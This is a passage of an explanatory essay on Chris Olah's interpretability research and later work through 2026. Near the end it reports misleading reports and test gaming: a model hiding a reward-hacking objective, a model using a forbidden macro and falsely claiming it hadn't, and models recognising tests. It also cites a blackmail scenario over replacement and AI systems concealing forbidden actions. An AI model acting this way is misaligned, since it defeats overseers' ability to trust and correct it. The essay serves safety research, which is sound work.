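The most rigorous evidence Olah knew of was a paper by Hilton and colleagues, who found that features became more interpretable as they trained models on increasingly diverse data. But the experiment varied the data, not the size of the model, which Olah partly acknowledged by calling it "a little bit different". A huge model trained on narrow data might therefore be no more interpretable than a small one.

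Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested something closer to his claim in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people nine images that strongly excite a unit of a network and nine that excite it least. Then they showed two new photographs and asked which excites the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine image models. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

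When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. Neither more parameters nor more training images improved scores much, and people did worse with the newest designs than with InceptionV1. Even 80% is a high estimate, because the new photographs were the most extreme cases available, and scores fell dramatically when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones.

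This result is evidence against the simple version of Olah's claim, but it doesn't settle it. The largest model was only 13 times the size of the smallest, far less than the gap between InceptionV1 and GPT-3. The test was also limited to individual units. If a large model has clean features but spreads each one over many neurons, people would still find the neurons confusing.

### Motifs and the 50-fold saving

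A network is easier to understand if the same patterns recur throughout it. Olah calls these patterns "motifs", a term from systems biology, where researchers look for recurring patterns of connections in biological networks. One example is the union in the dog-head circuit, where a neuron responds to either of two cases. Spotting a union doesn't save much work, but spotting equivariance has saved more than any other motif.

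Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe families of neurons that are transformed copies of one another. The copies may be rotated, enlarged, recoloured or flipped. Write x for a patch of an image, f(x) for the list of outputs from the family, and g for the transformation. The family is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

For ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, g turns the image by 36 degrees on the left-hand side of the equation and moves every output one place along the list on the right-hand side. The two operations give approximately the same result.

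The weights have the same symmetry. Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten full ones, making 100 pairs, each with its own grid of weights. If only the angle between the two detectors matters, there are just ten grids to understand, and the other 90 are rotated copies. Olah estimates a 50-fold reduction for the real curve circuit. The same reduction across all of GPT-3 would turn 3.5 million pieces into 70,000, or 70 for each of the 1,000 auditors, which starts to sound feasible.

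The team also tested the idea by building a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned its own versions of several families from InceptionV1, including the curve detectors and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction. (Its accuracy was "abysmal", but nobody had tried to tune it.)

However, there is little reason to expect a 50-fold saving everywhere. Rotated families are mostly found in early vision. By the middle layers, left-right pairs are more common, and these can only halve the work. Someone also has to go through the neurons to find each family, and one member may be wired slightly differently from the rest. In a language model, it isn't clear what would replace rotation, since sentences can't be rotated.

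### Larger structures, more people and automation

Olah thinks researchers may not need to study every circuit. He told 80,000 Hours that networks also contain larger structures, such as clusters of neurons that do similar things, which are a bit like tissues in the body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to analyse the foot, a researcher worried about manipulation could look for the part of a model involved in social reasoning and study only that.

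InceptionV1, where some layers split into parallel branches, provides a small example of studying only part of a model. Earlier researchers had found that the curve detectors were concentrated in one branch of their layer, so it made sense for Gorton to search only that branch when looking for more of them in 2024. But researchers can safely ignore part of a model only if they know that nothing dangerous is in it, and showing that no other part contains manipulation is much harder than finding the part that contains curves.

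Olah also suggested hiring more people to audit neural networks. He said having 1,000 people do this "doesn't seem entirely crazy" if society is going to rely on the networks where the stakes are high. Wiblin asked why not 100,000, which would reduce each person's share to 35 pieces. That number isn't absurd, since plenty of people already work on internet security and car safety. But companies keep releasing new models, and the auditors would have to redo any work that didn't carry over from the previous one.

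The remaining option was to have AI systems do the analysis. Olah called this a good fallback but not his favourite, partly for aesthetic reasons, since he likes the idea of humans understanding things. He also worried that combining immature ideas from AI alignment with equally immature ideas about circuits would create many points of failure.

Researchers have taken automation further than Olah seemed to want. Zimmermann and colleagues published their data partly so that others could build automatic measures of interpretability and train models to score well on them. In December 2025 Anthropic announced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in plain English. They make it very easy to ask what a model is representing, but Olah's worry applies in full because the answers come from another neural network that nobody fully understands. Researchers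 still need an independent way to check those answers.

### Neurons with several meanings

The arithmetic so far assumes that each neuron represents one thing, but many neurons don't. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something these have in common, such as a shape, but the neuron's feature visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

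Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible links between meanings, all represented by a single connection. Any of these links could be the reason for a large positive weight.

InceptionV1 sometimes seems to mix features that it had already separated. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it frees neurons for more important tasks. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

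A small example shows how the trick works. Take a layer that holds just two numbers, which for simplicity may be negative, and give it three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

A feature is read by multiplying each number in the layer by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the layer holds (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The usual max(0, …) step turns the negative readings into zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. Two numbers can therefore represent three features as long as the features seldom occur together.

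Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer of n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where identical directions score 1, so each extra feature causes only a little interference.

Olah said that nobody really knew why polysemantic neurons form, or whether they would disappear in very large models. A bigger model has more neurons, but it also has more things worth storing. He was most bothered that a feature could lie "between the neurons", contributing so little to each one that nobody would notice it. This also undermines the plan to study only the heart, because a feature for manipulation could be spread thinly over neurons that seem to be about fruit.

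Olah later became more confident about the cause and more worried about the consequences. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he described experiments on toy networks whose features the researchers knew exactly. When all the features were active all the time, a two-dimensional layer stored two of them. As the features became rarer, it stored as many as five. He also said that language models seem to have much more superposition than vision models, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier hope that features get clearer with scale. He now thought the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would "rise or fall" largely on this one problem.

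### Unfolding a network

*Zoom In* had already suggested solving this by "unfolding" a network into a larger one whose neurons each have a single meaning. Olah repeated the idea in the interview as an open question. Researchers later tried to do much the same thing with sparse autoencoders, at least for features.

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activities in a layer, x, and rebuilds it as

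x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how active that feature is. There can be many more features than neurons. In outline, training minimises

(error in rebuilding x) + λ · (sum of all the feature activities).

The second term is a penalty that pushes most features to zero on each input. Without it, the autoencoder could mix features in any way that rebuilt x. The hope is that the most efficient way to describe the layer with only a few features at a time is to use the features that the network itself uses.

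Gorton's return to InceptionV1 is a good test because researchers already knew the curve family well. The autoencoder had eight features for every neuron in the branch, and Gorton tested them with the same kind of artificial curves the original team had used. The autoencoder found the missing curve detectors, as well as features that closely matched the known curve neurons.

The autoencoder also made sense of neurons that had puzzled the original team. It broke down one second-layer neuron, which the team had been unable to categorise, into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and some complicated line patterns. Another neuron, which detects boundaries but responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur. Gorton checked features on photographs that activated them to different degrees,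 not just on the strongest examples, which can be misleading.

Whoever trains the autoencoder must still choose the number of features and the penalty λ. Gorton's leftover "double curve" feature shrank as λ went up, so what counts as a feature depends partly on the choice of λ. Unfolding also makes the scaling problem worse in one respect. With eight features per neuron in two neighbouring layers, there are up to 8 × 8 = 64 times as many possible connections between them, which could more than cancel the 50-fold reduction from equivariance. The hope is that most of these connections hardly matter.

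### Circuits in language models

The method would be of limited use if circuits existed only in image models. When Wiblin asked about GPT-3, Olah said he had only recently switched to language models. But he said his team had already worked out a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. "It actually seems quite easy," he said.

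Language models contain attention heads as well as ordinary neurons. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. For each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, which represents the kind of information relevant to that position, and another called a key, k, which represents the kind of information available there. The head multiplies one position's query by another position's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score, q·k. The higher the score, the more information the head moves from the key's position to the query's.

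In his later talk, Olah describes a circuit called an induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Zelda Okonkwo" and, a page later, "Zelda" again. The head finds the word after the earlier "Zelda" and copies it, predicting "Okonkwo" as the next word. This takes two layers of attention. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Okonkwo" is marked with "Zelda". The induction head then finds the word with that mark.

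Olah says that every large enough language model he has looked at has a visible bump in its training curve when induction heads form. He also says there is a fair amount of evidence that a generalised version of them drives much of what models learn from the text in their context. So he was right that circuits would carry over to language models, and induction heads seem to recur across those models much as curve detectors do across vision models.

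Researchers later used autoencoder features to find concepts in much larger models. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which steered conversations back to the bridge. This showed that a feature can affect what a model writes, but it didn't show how the model computes what it writes. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried to trace the computation with attribution graphs. For a single prompt, a graph shows which features were active, how they affected one another and how they led to the answer. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

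The graphs also left out what determines where attention heads attend. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case where this matters. They gave the same model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

Goel and colleagues traced the drop to attention. Harm-detecting features on the key side combined with a refusal feature on the query side to lower the score q·k for the correct answer, so the heads that would normally pick out that answer did not attend to it. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. They used their explanation to predict what this edit would do before making it, which is the kind of test Olah wanted. But they describe the work as preliminary, and it explains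 one narrow behaviour in a model that was already a year old.

Some of the newest methods don't trace circuits. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if you slightly changed each internal number. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed translation from a layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and learns to mostly ignore the noisy ones. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

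A lens like this covers an entire layer at once, which no hand-drawn circuit of a large model has done. However, it shows which concepts are present, not which weights produce them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its old focus on breaking models down completely into parts and now also studies them "at different levels of abstraction". This approach is closer to studying the tissues Olah talked about in 2021 than to studying the 3.5 million pieces.

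## How understanding networks is meant to make AI safer

How much of a network people need to understand depends on why they want to understand it. Olah's reason is safety, but he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't have "a very confident take" on what the safety problem is. He had often been wrong about machine learning, and he thought theorising about the dangers in advance could easily mislead people. He would rather look inside the systems to find out how they might be unsafe.

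### What tests miss

Developers test a model on the cases in their datasets and on whatever else they think to worry about. Olah is concerned about the "unknown unknowns", situations that go untested because nobody imagined them.

A good test result also doesn't show why the model did well. Olah gives the example of a model that behaves correctly to get reward from people rather than to help them. You can't tell the difference until the model finds a way to get the reward without helping. He saw a mild version of this in the language models of 2021, which would get a question wrong but answer it correctly when someone asked it differently. He called this lying, then decided "bullshit" was probably more accurate.

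Tests on smaller models may not warn you about larger ones either. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers make it bigger, but Olah points out that its score on a specific skill, such as arithmetic, can jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has ten digits and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. So a score can jump without any sudden change inside the model. Such jumps are still a safety problem, because a ten-step cyberattack also works only if every step does.

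Olah concludes that researchers should inspect the mechanism inside the model. If a model gets its answers by working out what a grader wants, that calculation happens somewhere in its activity, whether or not anyone wrote a test for it. The argument is strongest if researchers can understand the whole network. If they can inspect only part of it, they have to choose where to look and, as with tests, can miss problems they didn't anticipate.

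### Four levels of success

Wiblin asked how this research might actually prevent a failure. Olah described four levels of success, from best to worst:

1. People understand everything in a very powerful model, and can be confident that it isn't lying to them or manipulating them. This would need a solution to superposition and a way to cover the entire network.
2. People understand one critical part, such as social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative right now. They would need to find all of that part, wherever it is in the network.
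3. People catch problems with some probability, then start again with a new model. This needs a tool that is better than guessing, and a developer willing to throw away an expensive model.
4. People find enough problems in weaker models to tell society how common they are, even if nobody trusts the tools on the final system. For this to help, the weaker models have to fail in ways that resemble the later ones.

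Olah calls starting again a "mulligan", after the second try that golfers sometimes allow each other. The idea was already central to his thinking two years earlier. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger interviewed him at length for the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which lists four benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of importance, with the mulligan first. Olah called the post "pretty accurate" in a comment.

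The next two ideas were to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. Olah and his coauthors had warned that this kind of feedback could "lead to the model fooling us", since training would favour models that look good when examined with the tool. Neither idea gets much attention in the interview. Olah even says he likes that his research generally hasn't made models more capable, as deliberate design presumably would.

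How much a mulligan helps depends on how many newly trained models are dangerous. Suppose half are, and a check catches 80% of the dangerous ones without ever failing a safe one. The developer keeps training models until one passes. Out of every 100 models, 50 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones would pass, so the developer's chance of ending up with a dangerous model falls from 50% to about 17%. But if 90% of models are dangerous, the same check passes 18 dangerous models for every 10 safe ones, and the chance is 64%. These figures are made up, and they assume that the check works equally well on every attempt. Hubinger adds that a mulligan works as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools, and such deception is what many safety researchers worry about most.

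Wiblin objected that catching 80% of problems won't reassure people who expect AI to reach superintelligence very quickly, since a single missed error could then be catastrophic. Olah replied that he still hopes to catch all of them. He also thought most of these people should still want society to understand the risks better, because it's hard to get people to coordinate around an abstract problem, and a real example of a manipulative or treacherous system would be far more persuasive. This is a good reason to study weaker models early, but it doesn't help much with a dangerous model that has already passed the check.

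Anthropic later produced an example of that kind. In its blackmail exercise, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This fits what Olah said about persuasion. But the exercise tests what a model does, so this sort of evidence doesn't require looking inside a network.

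### Alien thoughts and microscope AI

A listener asked whether a superhuman system might think in ways that people can't understand. Olah cited a talk in which the designer Bret Victor responded to the mathematician Richard Hamming's suggestion that there could be "unthinkable thoughts". Victor said that people can't hear ultrasound but can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. Olah hopes interpretability tools can do the same for unfamiliar ideas. He expects features to keep getting clearer until models reach roughly human ability, after which their concepts may become alien. He said that understanding systems even slightly beyond human level would be "a pretty big safety win".

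The oscilloscope analogy leaves out the hard step of working out what an alien concept is. Engineers already knew what sound was when they built a machine to display it. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that even a familiar concept can be hard to extract. People understand each other's ideas easily, but neuroscientists still can't recover most of them from the wiring of a brain.

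If it did work, Olah would like to use it for microscope AI. Most plans for advanced AI involve an agent, which acts in the world, or an oracle, which gives advice. With a microscope AI, people would train a model on a lot of data and then learn from what is inside the model. In Hubinger's example, asking Google Translate for a translation uses it as an oracle, while using it as a microscope would give you access to all the linguistic knowledge it has picked up. People would still make the decisions, so the model would never need to act by itself. The name comes from Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuits.

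Olah admits that microscopes probably can't compete with agents, and companies have gone on to build agents. Filan noted that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. Since then, a very small chess study has provided some evidence that people can learn from a program's internals, in a way close to what Olah had in mind. Lisa Schut, Tom McGrath and colleagues extracted concepts from inside the chess program AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters, who then did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

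### Scaling laws for safety

Olah's other big hope came from his colleagues' work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The best known has roughly the form

L = a · N^(−k),

where L is the average error, N is the number of parameters, and a and k are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − k · log N,

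which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. If k were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have its error divided by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Olah finds it striking how straight the real lines are, since this makes it tempting to predict the performance of models that nobody can build yet.

Olah wondered whether scaling laws could also work for safety, an idea he credits to the physicist Jared Kaplan. Researchers would measure how well models of different sizes, trained with different amounts of human feedback, do what people want. If the results followed a law, researchers could estimate how much feedback a future model would need, and safety research wouldn't always lag behind new models.

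This has worked for at least one narrow problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models to score well on a small reward model that imitated human preferences, and used a larger model in place of the humans. With more training, the larger model's score rose and then fell. The shape of this curve changed smoothly with the size of the smaller model, so it was roughly predictable.

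But Olah argues that average error can fall smoothly while a new ability appears abruptly. If so, a smooth trend in a safety score could hide a new kind of misbehaviour. The score is also unreliable if the model can detect when someone is testing it.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had 17 employees at the time of the interview and planned to train large models. Wiblin asked whether doing so would speed up the development of the systems the company was worried about.

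Olah mainly argued that large models were coming anyway, and that they differ so much from small ones that safety researchers need to work on them directly. He estimated that researchers who rely on other people's models are one to three years behind. The delay is shorter for people at a company that trains large models and longer for academics with only a couple of GPUs. If the most important safety research can only be done on the most powerful systems, losing a couple of years could be a serious setback.

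Olah also argued to pessimists that if large models are inherently dangerous, the world probably needs something dramatic, such as a moratorium on models above a certain size. He didn't expect this to happen without compelling evidence, which he thought only work on large models could provide. He also said that failing to get the benefits of AI could be as bad as letting it go wrong. He was thinking of existing problems such as global poverty and factory farming, as well as future disasters.

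Wiblin suggested that Anthropic would account for a much larger share of the world's safety research than of its large-model research. Olah offered some illustrative figures. Imagine one lab that spends 5% of its effort on safety and another that spends 50%, and suppose that access to large models makes the second lab's safety work 20 times as effective. For every 100 units of effort, the labs produce

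5 × 1 = 5 and 50 × 20 = 1,000,

so the second lab does 200 times as much for safety.

Most of that advantage comes from the figure of 20, which Olah made up as an illustration. The figure also applies only if the other lab can't study large models. OpenAI could, and Olah gives his work on CLIP there as an example of research that needed them. Compared with a lab like that, the advantage would be closer to 10. The calculation also leaves out any harm from making other companies race.

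Olah took racing between AI labs seriously, but thought it depended more on how a lab behaves than on how much effort it puts into training models. It matters whether a lab's models are slightly smaller than the largest existing ones or larger, and a flashy demo can attract far more investment than a dry technical result.

Anthropic was cautious at first. It says it held back its first Claude model in 2022 and began releasing models once the gap with the public state of the art was smaller. Its models now compete with the best in the world, and by October 2026 it had filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic having very good models is "not entirely a good thing". He also thought a leaked Anthropic draft for an AI law was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. It's impossible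 to know how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, but Olah's claim that any acceleration would be "pretty marginal" was much easier to believe when the company had 17 people.

The argument about access has held up better, because Anthropic's interpretability researchers now study the company's models before release.

### What audits have found

Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress with what Hubinger calls the auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at examples of the network's errors.

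In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar game with a language model. They trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective hidden. Then they gave it to four teams that didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show that interpretability would have been enough.

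Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got closer to showing that. Their tool uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns a list of internal activity, h, into a written explanation. The second reads only the explanation and produces a guess, ĥ, at the original list. Training reduces the squared difference

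‖h − ĥ‖²,

so the first copy has to write down whatever the second one needs. AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour, and they could succeed without the training data.

Anthropic has also used the tool on its own models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations showed the model repeatedly representing the user as really a native speaker of the other language, well before it produced any text in that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, then looked for such examples and found them.

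A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what Olah feared. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line to the script saying it hadn't. It never wrote why, but the tool's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

The explanations often get details wrong. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a source that the text never mentions. You can check that mistake against the text, but nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an indirect test. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference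 to the model. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, which is decent evidence that the explanation reflected something real in its activity.

Interpretability has also exposed a problem with the tests themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model might just have recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of this recognition, some of the bad behaviour came back, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. Opus 4.6 later refused to blackmail the engineer and never wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations of its activity included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

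In 2021, Olah couldn't say that interpretability had led to a fix. The clearest example of one is still the defence that stops CLIP from reading misleading labels. With large language models, researchers have had more success diagnosing problems than fixing them. Finding the bad data behind the language switching gives developers specific data to remove, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 improved the test more than the model.

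### The argument over strategy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted much more than this. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools miss too much for a clean result to prove that a model is honest, and he didn't expect them to become reliable enough in time. He still wanted to use them as one safeguard among several.

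His team had already become disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which just fits one direction in the model's activity to labelled examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could test on today's models. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was their motivating example.

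Anthropic's team also changed direction over the following year, and Lindsey writes that it now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two reasons for this support Olah's original case for looking inside models. First, reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" when they did it.

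Some researchers are still trying to understand whole networks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a 2025 survey, estimated that 100 to 200 people were working full-time on reverse-engineering, far fewer than the 1,000 auditors Olah had imagined. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model with a single layer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They explain that even with a perfect list of features, superposition can put large weights between features that never interact, so the weights suggest circuits that don't exist. Investors are also still interested in this ambitious approach. According to The Information, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the startup Goodfire in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work there.

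The better strategy depends partly on how hard alignment is, which Olah has never claimed to know. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger uses Olah's graph of a range of possible difficulties. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Probes and written explanations can already catch some problems in today's models, but they would be much less reliable against a model that had learned to hide from them. The fuller understanding Olah wanted would matter most for such a model.
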